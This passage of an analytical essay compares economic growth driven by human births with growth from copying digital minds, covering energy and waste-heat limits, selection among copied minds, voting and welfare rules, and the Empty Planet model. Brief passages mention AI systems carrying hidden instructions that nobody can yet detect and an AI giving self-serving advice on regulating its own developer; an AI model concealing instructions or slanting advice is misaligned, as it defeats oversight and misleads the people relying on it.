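where E is this year's emissions. With d at 1.8% and population shrinking by 0.2% a year, the total is 50 times this year's emissions, roughly what people have already emitted. Keeping population constant instead would add only about five years' worth. Budolfson and colleagues also find that the larger population eventually has a higher income per head in all 192 versions of their model, mainly because it produces more ideas. Income per head is lower for the first few decades, while the extra children are too young to work.

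The formula requires d, the rate at which emissions per person fall, to be larger than g, the rate of population growth. Births at the biological ceiling would break this condition, because population would grow at 4% a year while emissions per person fell at 1.8%, so annual emissions would keep rising. The finding is therefore good evidence about a return to replacement fertility, but not about families of nine.

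The timing argument fails for digital minds. Raising population growth by 0.2 percentage points takes about 50 years to make the population 10% larger than it would otherwise be. Copies that multiply at 80% a year become 10% more numerous in about six weeks, too soon for the energy supply to get cleaner first. If energy use grew at 45% a year, emissions would fall only if the carbon emitted per unit of energy fell by more than a third every year.

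Most of the power stations would be new. If all the additional ones were solar or nuclear, emissions would stay close to their present level however many digital minds there were. A larger economy could also more easily afford to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a point Budolfson and colleagues make about larger human populations. The warming from copying digital minds would depend mainly on which kind of power stations investors built, and investors in a hurry might choose whatever they could connect soonest.

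### Shulman's energy budget

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, even when it comes from clean sources, and the Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls this heat strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. That is true for any given hardware, but more efficient chips can do more computation per watt.

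In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates how many minds the Earth could support. About 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would provide at least a million watts for each of the world's eight billion people, or 8,000 terawatts in total. If digital minds were as efficient as brains, that would support

1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 brain equivalents per person

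or 10,000 robots that each used as much power as a human body. At $100 an hour, 50,000 people working around the clock would cost about $44 billion a year.

The figure of 50,000 digital workers per person depends on future hardware and software matching the brain's efficiency. At 1,800 watts per worker, the same budget would support about 560 per person, and at 18,000 watts only 56. Shulman argues that brains prove such efficiency is physically possible. This is a strong argument about what engineers could eventually achieve, but it gives no basis for estimating how long they would take.

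Supplying the budget of 8,000 terawatts with solar panels that averaged 50 watts per square metre would take 160 million square kilometres, more than all the land on Earth. Doubling the panels' efficiency would halve that area. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and he imagines putting panels on floating platforms, though he accepts that people might prefer to leave the oceans empty.

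How much energy people could use without overheating the planet depends on its source. Nuclear power adds heat that would not otherwise be there. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For modest increases this gives

warming ≈ 64°C × added heat / 120,000 terawatts

before feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming. Today's 20 terawatts warm the planet by only about 0.01°C on average, but 8,000 terawatts of nuclear power would warm it by more than 4°C. Solar panels would add much less, because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the surface anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they absorb more sunlight than whatever they cover. A budget of 8,000 terawatts is therefore much more plausible with solar power than with nuclear.

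### Years to the limit

Going from 20 to 8,000 terawatts is a 400-fold increase. If energy use grows at the same rate g as output, this increase takes ln(400)/g years. If the energy needed per unit of output falls at a rate e, energy use grows at g − e and the increase takes ln(400)/(g − e) years. The illustration below also includes a single hundredfold improvement in efficiency.

| Source of growth | Output growth | No efficiency gain | Energy per unit of output falls 2% a year | One hundredfold gain |
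|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births at the biological ceiling | 5.6% | 107 years | 166 years | 189 years |
| Births, with 20 surviving children each at age 25 | 9.8% | 61 years | 77 years | 108 years |
| Copies, in Hanson's model | 45% | 13 years | 14 years | 24 years |
| Automated economy that doubles every year | 69% | 9 years | 9 years | 15 years |

The last row uses the doubling time that Binder estimates for a fully automated economy.

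Efficiency gains of 2% a year postpone reaching the limit by nearly 60 years when growth comes from births at the ceiling, but by less than a year when it comes from copying at 45%. At 45%, a hundredfold efficiency gain adds only ten years. The exact limit also matters little at that rate. If people accepted only 1°C of direct warming from nuclear power, the limit would be about 1,900 terawatts, and growth at 45% would reach it in 10 years instead of 13. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes the astrophysicist E. J. Chaisson's warning that waste heat could warm the Earth by about 3°C within 1,000 years, but by the formula above, growth at 45% would do so in under 13 years.

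Efficiency would also improve unevenly, because computing is still far less efficient than the brain while physical production has much less room to improve. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares the energy that industry uses to make 123 materials with the thermodynamic minimum. Bulk processes such as steelmaking are already fairly close to that minimum. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that gains from software and chip design will eventually level off too, and could slow long before they reach physical limits.

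These limits do not rule out a short burst of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even without more efficient use of either. At 30% a year, that would take about 17 years. Fixed resources are therefore a stronger argument against 45% annual growth if it has to last a century rather than a decade.

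### Rising rents and crowded minds

Growth would probably slow well before the economy reached a physical limit, because scarce resources would become expensive. With the Cobb–Douglas formula used earlier, the owners of a fixed resource receive a constant share of output, so rent per unit rises as fast as output. A plot of land that rents for $1,000 a year would rent for about $1,750 after ten years of growth at 5.6%, and for about $90,000 after ten years at 45%. If nothing could substitute for the land, the owners' share would grow too, and rents would rise even faster.

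Shulman expects natural resources to gain value relative to older machines and equipment, because factories can make more machines, which keeps their price close to the cost of production, while the Earth's surface is fixed. He also expects a lawyer's time to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a slice of toast, because the number of digital minds could grow far more than the energy supply.

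Fixed resources also reduce how much each additional mind adds to output. Suppose the number of workers and all the capital they use double ten times, to about 1,000 times the original amount. This takes 173 years at 4% growth a year and less than nine years at 80%. The table shows output per mind after this growth, relative to a starting level of 100, if technology improves at 1% a year.

| How the workforce grows | Fixed resources account for 5% of output | Fixed resources account for 23% |
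|---|---|---|
| Births at 4% a year | 400 | 115 |
| Copies at 80% a year | 77 | 22 |

Crowding is equally severe for both routes, but births add people slowly enough that better technology can make up for it. This illustration overstates the problem with copying digital minds if digital researchers speed up technological progress, as they probably would.

Once energy use reached a fixed limit, a new digital mind could run only by outbidding someone else for power. The price of electricity would rise until the least productive minds earned just enough to pay for it (their subsistence cost). After that, the number of digital minds could grow only as fast as each mind's energy use fell, or as they took energy from other uses. People would pay the same energy prices to heat their homes and produce food.

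A market alone would not enforce a heat limit, because each power station warms the whole planet while its owner keeps the profit. Shulman suggests that countries might receive quotas for heat emissions, perhaps according to population. Dividing the 8,000 terawatts equally would give every person a million watts to use or rent out, but new copies of digital minds would soon exhaust the total if each could claim a share.

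### Why space does not remove the limit

Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. Growth at 45% a year would use all of it in 48 years, and growth at 5.6% in about 380.

Digital minds could use resources in space more easily than people. Computers in orbit could send their results back to Earth, and Hanson noted in 1994 that emulations could travel over ordinary communication lines. People would need spacecraft, air and food. If eight billion people had children as fast as biology allows, about 320 million people would have to leave in the first year to keep Earth's population constant.

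Beyond the solar system, distance sets the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that access to space might grow no faster than the speed of light allows. After t years of expansion in every direction, settlers could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Its volume grows with the cube of time, so

maximum growth rate of reachable space = 3 / t

This rate is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Exponential growth at any constant rate, through births or copying, must eventually outpace it.

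The nearby part of the galaxy has about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so a thousand years of expansion at the speed of light would reach roughly 17 million stars. An economy that had already filled one solar system and grew at 45% a year would need that many stars after 37 years. Growth could average at most about 1.7% a year over those thousand years. Over 10,000 years, even if stars were equally common all the way out, the average could be no more than 0.24%, which is slower than the world's population is growing now.

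## How fast society would have to change

At 45% growth a year, the economy would reach Shulman's energy limit in about 13 years, before a child born at the start had finished school. Until then, people would have to live with that growth under laws and customs made for much slower change. Growth through births would give them decades to adjust.

### Growth within a generation

The illustrative table below uses the growth rates calculated earlier from Hanson's model. It shows how large the economy would be, relative to its starting size, after a 25-year generation and after a four-year term of office.

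| Source of growth | Output growth | Doublings in 25 years | Output after 25 years | Output after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births, at Hanson's rate | 4.3% | 1.6 | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| Births at the biological ceiling | 5.6% | 2 | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Births, with 20 surviving children each at age 25 | 9.8% | 3.5 | 12 times | 1.5 times |
| Copies of machine workers | 45% | 16 | 77,000 times | 6 times |

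The first three rows have precedents. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1980, although it could borrow much of its technology from richer countries. No large economy has sustained growth close to 45% a year, and such growth could not last 25 years on Earth unless each unit of output took far less energy to produce.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that fixed election cycles would make little sense if the economy grew as fast as it possibly could. It would be like having a British prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1800, and to fit that growth into a four-year term, output would have to double about every seven months. At 45% growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take ten years, enough time for two or three elections. With births at the ceiling, it would take 82 years.

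Rapid economic growth would seem slower to a mind that runs faster than a human one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, an economy that doubles every 18 months would take 1,500 subjective years to double. That mind would have plenty of time to adapt, but people, and any institution that had to wait for them, would not.

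Governments could also make decisions faster, since Shulman expects AI to advise politicians, officials and voters. But in the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that people would need a way to know whether to trust the advice. A government that asked an AI how to regulate the AI's own developer would have reason to doubt the answer. Even with perfect advice, voters would need time to argue and change their minds.

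### Hanson's growth eras

Past growth offers some reason to think that the economy could go much faster than 45% a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the last two million years into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. A new era begins when a faster-growing way of producing things, such as farming, becomes large enough to dominate the economy. For comparison, he adds the growth of animal brains before there were humans. His preferred version of the model gives these doubling times:

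| Era | What doubles | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before humans | Size of the largest animal brain | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | 140 times |

If the next era speeds up growth by one of these three factors, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. No plausible birth rate could produce growth that fast. If output doubled every two weeks with no gains in efficiency, the economy would reach the energy limit in about four months.

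The forecast rests on only three cases, one of which compares growth in brain size with growth in economic output. Another version of Hanson's model fits the history almost as well and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also an estimate of where growth was heading. Output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and in the model the 6.3-year rate took over around 2020. World growth has not sped up since then.

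Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the two conditions Hanson attached to his forecast. Growth must really come in such eras, and the next change must resemble the earlier ones. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel doubts the first condition. He suspects that growth within each era may have been too messy to describe beyond a rough upper limit on its speed. Another commenter points out that, by Hanson's logic, a further era could follow within days, with output doubling every few seconds.

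In the later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century. That seems about right. Farming and industry show that growth can jump by a large factor, but two jumps are too few to predict the size or date of a third.

### Selection among copied minds

Fast copying could change which values are common as quickly as it changed the number of minds. In Hanson's example of the contract lawyer, the emulation most willing to be copied ends up with the most copies. The copies would inherit her values almost exactly, so those values would become common.

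For example, suppose one emulation in a thousand accepts copying on terms that all the others refuse. If its copies double in number each round while the number of other emulations stays the same, they will be in the majority after ten rounds. More generally,

years to a majority = ln((1 − s) / s) / d

where s is the group's starting share and d is how much faster it grows than everyone else. If s is 0.001 and the copies multiply at 80% a year, they need 8.6 years. A group of people with the same starting share, growing at the 4% ceiling among people whose numbers stay constant, would need 173 years. Starting from one in a million instead of one in a thousand only doubles these times.

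The human figure also assumes that all children share their parents' values, but children inherit a mixture of two parents' genes and learn from friends, teachers and television. Selection for large families therefore works much more slowly than the formula implies. Hanson expects lenders to speed up selection among emulations by lending to the people whose copies are most likely to repay them.

Hanson expects selection to favour the highest long-run return on spending, rather than copying for its own sake. Suppose two families have $1 million each. One spends all of it on 100 copies and then grows at 5% a year. The other makes 50 copies, spends the rest on training them and grows at 25% a year. The second family will be larger within four years.

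The same process would change attitudes to deletion. A copy might cost $10,000 and have a one-in-ten chance of earning $200,000, but otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Anyone who thinks of that loss as death would probably refuse to make the copy. Hanson suggests that others would see it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only what had happened since the last copy. Ten such ventures would cost them $100,000 and bring in $200,000 on average, so their families would grow faster.

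Hanson thinks the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. Raising an emulated child, even if it were possible, would cost far more than copying a trained adult, and the child would rarely earn enough to make up the difference. Emulations who spent their money on raising children would therefore become a shrinking share of the population.

This argument is convincing about the direction of selection but less convincing about how far selection would go. Hanson expects culture to influence copies less than children, because copying transmits values reliably. But copies would keep learning after they were made, and a million copies of one person might all find the same new idea persuasive. A change of mind could then spread through all the copies faster than selection could reverse it.

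With designed AI, customers and developers select which models spread. A company runs more copies of the models that sell, and it can change a model's dispositions in the next round of training without waiting for one type to outnumber another. Values could therefore change even faster than among emulations. The direction would depend on what developers wanted and how well their training methods worked.

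### Whether valuable traits would survive

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries that competition could remove the things that make life worth living. Evolution has produced consciousness, humour and friendship, but this does not show that it will preserve them. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that they will last, though he does not predict that they will disappear.

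In one of his scenarios, emulations start paying specialised modules to do mental work they used to do themselves, first their accounts, then their letters, and eventually their decisions. Those who prefer to think for themselves lose business to those who don't. The result could be a very rich society with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work.

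Bostrom considers the reply that play and art would survive as signals. A peacock's tail attracts mates because only a healthy bird can grow one, and people may tell jokes or write poetry partly for similar reasons. But emulations would reproduce without mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better evidence of its abilities than a poem. Some signals of this kind, such as fights over status, aren't worth keeping anyway.

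The main disagreement with Hanson is over how much of what people value also makes them productive. Hanson expects leisure to survive wherever it raises productivity enough to make up for the time it takes. This is plausible for emulations of whole human brains, which would probably need rest and company to work well. But it is much less reassuring once engineers can take minds apart and redesign them, because a redesigned worker might need neither. Bostrom's worry therefore applies more strongly to designed AI and heavily modified emulations than to the first copies of human volunteers.

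Those who kept their old values might survive as property owners, even as a tiny share of the population. Bostrom doubts they could protect their property forever. Even if they could, he says, the outcome would be a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

This kind of selection could also act on human reproduction. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does. Selection for larger families would take many generations, and the resulting people would still have human minds.

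### Votes, payments and replacement

Many institutions work only because new people arrive slowly. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives the vote to a million digital minds, whose number then doubles every nine months. They would outnumber the human voters in a little over four years, about one term of office. A human community that started with a million voters and grew at 4% a year would take about a century to outnumber the rest of the electorate, if the rest stayed at 50 million. People also have to wait until they are 18 to vote, so politicians can anticipate each new generation of voters.

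According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a majority of digital minds would be entitled, on ordinary democratic principles, to control taxes, benefits and even property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them, which would stop a rich person from winning an election by paying for more voters. But this rule would become harder to defend over time, because after 20 years a thousand copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would still have a thousandth of a vote. Hanson thinks that large families of copies could at least easily agree on a legislative representative.

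If a government paid every person and digital mind the same amount, each new claimant would shrink everyone's share, which is the common-pool problem described earlier. Paying whoever would benefit most would not help humans either, because the money that keeps one person alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. To protect human incomes, the government would have to favour humans or limit copying.

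Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits would be fair by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict its use, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. They might set quotas, or require parents to deposit enough money to meet each child's needs. If those rules would be fair to humans, similar rules could be fair to digital minds. This is a good defence of limits on how fast anyone may reproduce, but it does not justify paying less to a digital mind that already exists if it has the same needs and moral status as a human.

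High human fertility would eventually put pressure on elections and public budgets too. The Haredim could make up about a fifth of Israel's population by 2065, so the country has about four decades to debate school and tax policy. Growth at the 4% ceiling would speed up such changes, but governments would still have time to revise the rules between generations.

Replacing old digital minds with new ones has no close human equivalent. People retire when younger workers replace them, but they go on living. An owner with limited hardware could delete a digital worker as soon as a better version appeared and start the new one immediately. An owner who replaced all of a data centre's million minds every six months would delete two million a year, compared with about 12,500 deaths a year among a million people who each lived to 80. The deleted minds would be mature adults who could have lived much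 longer, so if they had moral status, Shulman and Bostrom think they might have an especially strong claim to more time.

An owner could save an old mind instead of deleting it, since storage is cheap, but a saved mind experiences nothing until someone runs it again. Developers might also design minds that don't object to being replaced. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to build in this consent, and compare it with engineering a child to have particular desires. They see a difference, because engineering a child would override a natural starting point, while a developer has to give a new AI some set of preferences. This answers one objection to designing such minds, but deletion could still deprive a mind of something valuable even if it didn't object.

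### Who could slow it down

In the first 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that even people who favour fast growth might be content for the economy to double every year instead of every month. A thousandfold increase in output would then take ten years instead of ten months. The extra time could help governments keep control of powerful AI, or prepare defences against new biological weapons before anyone used them. During the two years it might take to pass a law, the economy would grow only fourfold, whereas at one doubling a month it would reach the energy limit within the first year.

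But fear can also push countries to grow faster. If two countries start out equal and one grows at 45% a year while the other limits itself to 30%, the first will have an economy twice as large after five years and more than four times as large after ten. The slower country might worry that it could no longer defend itself. Births create much less of this pressure. After ten years, a country whose output grew at 5.6% because of large families would be only 14% ahead of one growing at 4.3%, and most of the extra people would still be children.

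Shulman compares this with nuclear technology. Many countries have restricted nuclear power without weakening their security much, and France could not supply cheap nuclear electricity to the whole world. But every great power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. An automated economy would offer military power and enormous wealth, so he expects some country to welcome the factories if others refuse them. He also thinks voters would object to a long delay if they knew more growth would soon bring cures for diseases that were killing people.

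Even so, Shulman has "reasonable hope" that countries would avoid the very highest speed. He thinks an agreement between the great powers could slow growth significantly if it eased their fear of falling behind, but he doubts they would slow it drastically.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about anything short of worldwide coordination. A country could tax the most ruthless kinds of digital mind and subsidise those with traits people value, but it would then grow more slowly than rivals that did neither. It might even abandon the policy early because it expected to fall behind. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control selection in the long run. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. He sees a long historical trend towards larger-scale political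 cooperation, but warns that a singleton could also become a permanent, oppressive regime.

Hanson's 1994 essay argues against delaying emulation, because if governments held it back while computers kept getting cheaper, the eventual change would be more sudden. If prices halved every two years, a ten-year delay would let the same money run 32 times as many emulations on the first day. Copies of the first few dozen people to be emulated might then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. This is a strong objection to a ban on emulation alone, but a much weaker one to a limit that also covers chip production, because hardware could not then build up during the delay.

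In the second 80,000 Hours interview, from 2024, Shulman says he thinks slowing AI development would do most good later, when AI is doing most of the research and six months might allow as much progress as several years do now. He did not support a proposed six-month pause in training large models, partly because companies could have kept building chip factories and data centres in the meantime. A voluntary pause would also have given an advantage to the companies that cared least about the risks. For that later period, he would prefer a binding international agreement or, failing that, a race in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend an extra six months or a year on safety.

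Governments would have to prepare for such an agreement long before then. They would need to know where the advanced chips were, and each side would need some assurance that the other's AI systems had no hidden instructions. Shulman says nobody can yet check for hidden instructions reliably. If AI capabilities came to double every month, there would be no time to set up a system for tracking chips, let alone negotiate a treaty.

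## Whether births still matter once minds can be copied

Nobody can copy a digital mind until someone works out how to make one, and for now that research depends on people. Births could therefore affect when copying begins, even if they add little to growth afterwards.

How much extra births could speed up the arrival of digital minds depends on how far off digital minds are. Suppose births are 10% higher from now on, a constant share of people do research from age 25 to 65, and progress depends only on the total years of research. If digital minds are 30 years away, the extra births bring them forward by about 11 days, because the first extra researchers start work only in year 25. If digital minds are 100 years away, they arrive about five years sooner.

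### Growth with a shrinking population

Most growth models assume that population is constant or growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, models a population that shrinks forever and finds that living standards level off while the number of people falls towards zero. He calls this the Empty Planet result.

It follows from adding up all future research. If the number of researchers is R today and falls at a rate s, then

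total future research = R / s

At s = 1%, all future researchers together do only as much work as today's would do in 100 years. In the research formula used earlier, where d measures how fast ideas get harder to find, living standards then level off at

(1 + d × g / s)^(1/d)

times their present level, where g is their growth rate today. If g and s are both 1% and d is 3, people end up only 59% richer than now. Growth falls below 0.3% a year within 50 years. Jones gives a range of 60% to 90% for plausible values, and 170% if ideas do not get harder to find at all.

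A small population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. If the number of researchers stayed constant, living standards would triple in about 1,000 years and would still be rising, though more and more slowly. If the population shrank, the buildings and machines it inherited would not keep incomes growing. Capital per person would rise indefinitely only if the population shrank faster than capital wore out. Jones estimates that capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, while the population might shrink by perhaps 1%.

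He also considers a government that can choose the best possible birth rate. Population and living standards can both grow indefinitely if it acts early enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on leads to an empty planet.

Falling birth rates have not reduced output per worker so far. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises a comparison of countries between 1950 and 2020 by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues. One fewer birth a year per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% more output per worker in 2020. Countries with fewer births also had more automation patents, perhaps because workers were scarce.

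These results suggest that low fertility has two opposite effects on when digital minds arrive. It reduces the number of future researchers, but it also gives companies more reason to automate work in the meantime. The results do not test Jones's model, because a country with few births can use ideas from other countries, an option the world as a whole lacks.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the size of the economy. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that innovation has kept pace with economic activity because two effects roughly cancel out. People find the easiest ideas first, but a richer world has better tools for finding the rest. If the economy shrank to half its peak, innovation would therefore fall to half its peak rate or less. Firms would also lose economies of scale, since fewer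 customers would share the fixed costs of a factory or complex software.

A reader objects that innovation would then slow down, not halt. That is true of any particular year, but the total still to come would be limited, as in Jones's model. Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* estimates this total. If an economy has been doubling every D years and then starts halving every H years, all its future output equals what it would have produced in

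D × log₂(1 + H/D)

more years of growth at the old rate. Hanson sets D at 24 years, assumes that output falls as fast as population, and adds 30 years of growth before the decline begins:

| Children per woman | Years for population to halve | Years' worth of innovation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |

The true figures should be somewhat lower, because growth would slow before it reversed. The fertility rate in the middle row is plausible. In an example from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (*Terra Incognita*, 2026), average fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3 although three-quarters of women have the same number of children as before. CHIP's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) reports that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, which fits Hanson's 30 years. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion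 in the 2080s.

Another reader suggests that with much better institutions, a tenth as many people could innovate more than the world does now. By Jones's formula, if every researcher suddenly became ten times as productive but the population kept shrinking, living standards would still stop growing, though at 3.1 times their present level instead of 1.6.

Hanson's main exception is that cheap human-level AI might arrive before the economy has shrunk too far. Machines could then replace the missing people, and innovation would continue. He thought this would be hard to achieve in time.

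### AI progress and Hanson's deadline

That doubt is hard to defend in late 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check, and that more useful AI speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) notes that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

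Some people at the leading laboratories expect fully automated AI research by 2028. Even if it arrived 25 years later, in 2053, it would still come before the population peak projected by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. A child born today would have had only a few years to contribute by then.

Many economists expect a much slower change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites as an example Jones and Tonetti's paper on weak links, in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might not become detectable until after 2100. In Hanson's middle case, the economy would have been shrinking for more than 40 years by 2100, and innovation would be about 40% slower than at its peak.

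But AI could prevent a pause with much smaller productivity gains than an explosion would require. If d is 3 and the number of human researchers falls by 1% a year, ideas can keep growing at 1% a year as long as AI tools make each researcher 4% more productive every year, which means doubling their productivity about every 17 years. A long pause would therefore require AI to stall almost completely, or governments to stop it. Hanson warns that policies to slow AI would make the deadline harder to meet.

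### Earlier births and the number of future minds

Once copying begins, part of the remaining case for births is that a baby boom today might make the population larger for thousands of years, because children have children of their own. Anyone who thinks more good lives make the world better would count this as an enormous benefit.

The main reply rests on the possibility of artificial people, meaning digital minds whose lives matter morally as much as a human's. They would be cheap to create, could live where humans can't and might never die. In the futures with the most people, almost everyone would then be artificial. Their number would depend on energy, hardware and what their makers wanted, not on how many humans had been born before them. So extra births now would add to the population for a few centuries at most.

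Shulman's energy budget could support 50,000 brain equivalents for each of eight billion people, or 400 trillion in all. An extra billion humans would add one person for every 400,000 brain equivalents. Even if 10% more humans meant 10% more digital minds at the start, copies multiplying at 80% a year would make up that difference in about six weeks.

This reply can work even if artificial people are far off or may never exist. A probability above 50% that they will exist within a thousand years might seem enough. Even 10% might be enough, because futures with artificial people would have much larger populations than futures without them. The 10% claim assumes that a small chance of a vast population should outweigh a large chance of an ordinary one, which many philosophers dispute when the chance is very small.

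What happens during the intervening thousand years also matters. If eight billion people shrank by 1% a year for 900 years, about a million would be left, and they would be unlikely to invent anything that eight billion had not. The reply therefore works only if digital minds arrive within the next century or so, or if fertility recovers, which selection for large families might bring about. AI progress makes digital minds by then much more plausible than they looked a few years ago. But that progress doesn't settle whether such minds would be conscious, so artificial people in the moral sense remain less likely than digital workers.

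The other premise, that later numbers do not depend on earlier births, could fail if people made a lasting agreement before the number of digital minds reached its limit. Suppose countries divided the right to emit heat according to their populations on a certain date, and never revised the shares. A country whose population had grown by 4% a year for the previous ten years would receive 49% more than if its population had stayed constant, and could support 49% more digital minds. Babies would count towards the share as soon as they were born.

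Such an agreement would mostly change whose descendants and copies filled the world, while the total population stayed the same. The total would also change if the people alive at the time agreed to limit all future population in proportion to their own number, perhaps to keep average living standards high. But they would have to care about population long after their deaths or live very long lives, and someone would have to enforce the limit against everyone who wanted more copies. This possibility is a reason to take the date of any agreement seriously, but not to expect that more births would improve its terms.

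### Dividing human income and votes

Births would still determine how many people share the income from human-owned capital, but this hardly matters while output grows at 45% a year. If humans keep a fixed share of output, capital income per person grows at 43.5% a year with population growth of 1.5%, and at 41% if births raise population growth to its 4% ceiling. After ten years, it would be 77 times its original level in the first case and 60 times in the second, a difference that would deter few parents from having another child.

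Growth of 45% cannot last, however, and people could go on having large families after it ended. This illustration shows how long capital income per person takes to double or halve:

| Output growth | Constant population | Population growing at 1.5% | Population growing at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | doubles in 1.5 years | doubles in 1.6 years | doubles in 1.7 years |
| 5% | doubles in 14 years | doubles in 20 years | doubles in 69 years |
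| 1% | doubles in 69 years | halves in 139 years | halves in 23 years |
| None | stays the same | halves in 46 years | halves in 17 years |

If output growth dropped to 1% after the ten-year boom and population kept growing at 4%, people would lose the whole 60-fold gain in about 137 years, when there would be nearly three trillion of them. This could lead to the future Bostrom describes in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, where poor humans live idly on meagre savings, surrounded by anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality that most of them can't afford.

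Who bears the cost depends on how people come to own capital. If parents leave it to their children, large families mostly dilute their own wealth. With four surviving children per person and capital growing at 1% a year, each child would inherit about a third of what a parent had owned 31 years earlier. If a public fund instead pays everyone equally, small families share the cost. A fund set up during the boom could easily promise every newborn a full share, and that promise might be very hard to withdraw once growth slowed.

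Fewer births would also keep human work scarce. Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, expects the relative returns to being human to rise as the number of people falls and the number of AI agents reaches the billions. His examples include entertainers, politicians and entrepreneurs.

Each new voter reduces everyone else's influence, however fast the economy grows. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggests that if a person and all their copies share one vote, copies that have changed enough could leave and get their own votes, under a yearly quota tied to economic growth. If the same quota applied to children who grew up and left home, 45% economic growth would allow votes for all of them, even with births at the 4% ceiling. At 1% growth, most young adults would have to wait for a vote. Few people would accept that rule for their own children, so the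 human electorate would probably keep growing with births even if the law limited votes for copies.

### When births would matter again

A permanent worldwide ban on digital minds would make growth depend on births again. Returning to replacement fertility would avoid the Empty Planet result, although growth would keep slowing. A temporary ban would matter much less. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, there would be 18% fewer of them at the end of a 20-year ban. To make up for a permanent ban with births, governments would need to act decades before the shortage appeared. Overcoming Bias points out that if they hoped to rely on artificial wombs or longer fertile lives, researchers would have to perfect these before innovation slowed.

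Births would also matter more if AI never learned to do certain essential parts of research. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If people always had to do a tenth of the work, AI would in effect make every researcher ten times as productive. With a population shrinking at 1% a year, living standards would still level off at about three times today's. Births would remain decisive in the long run, but people would have more time to choose what to do about them.

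Finally, digital minds might do all the work but not matter morally, for instance because they were not conscious. Births would then add little to output but would determine how many lives there were to benefit from it. At today's energy use per person, Shulman's budget would support 3.2 trillion humans, if they could find enough room and food. The population would take 150 years to reach that size with births at the 4% ceiling, and would never reach it at replacement fertility. Starting with 10% more people would shorten the 150 years by less than two and a half. The number of lives would therefore depend much more on whether people later wanted large families than on how many children they have now.
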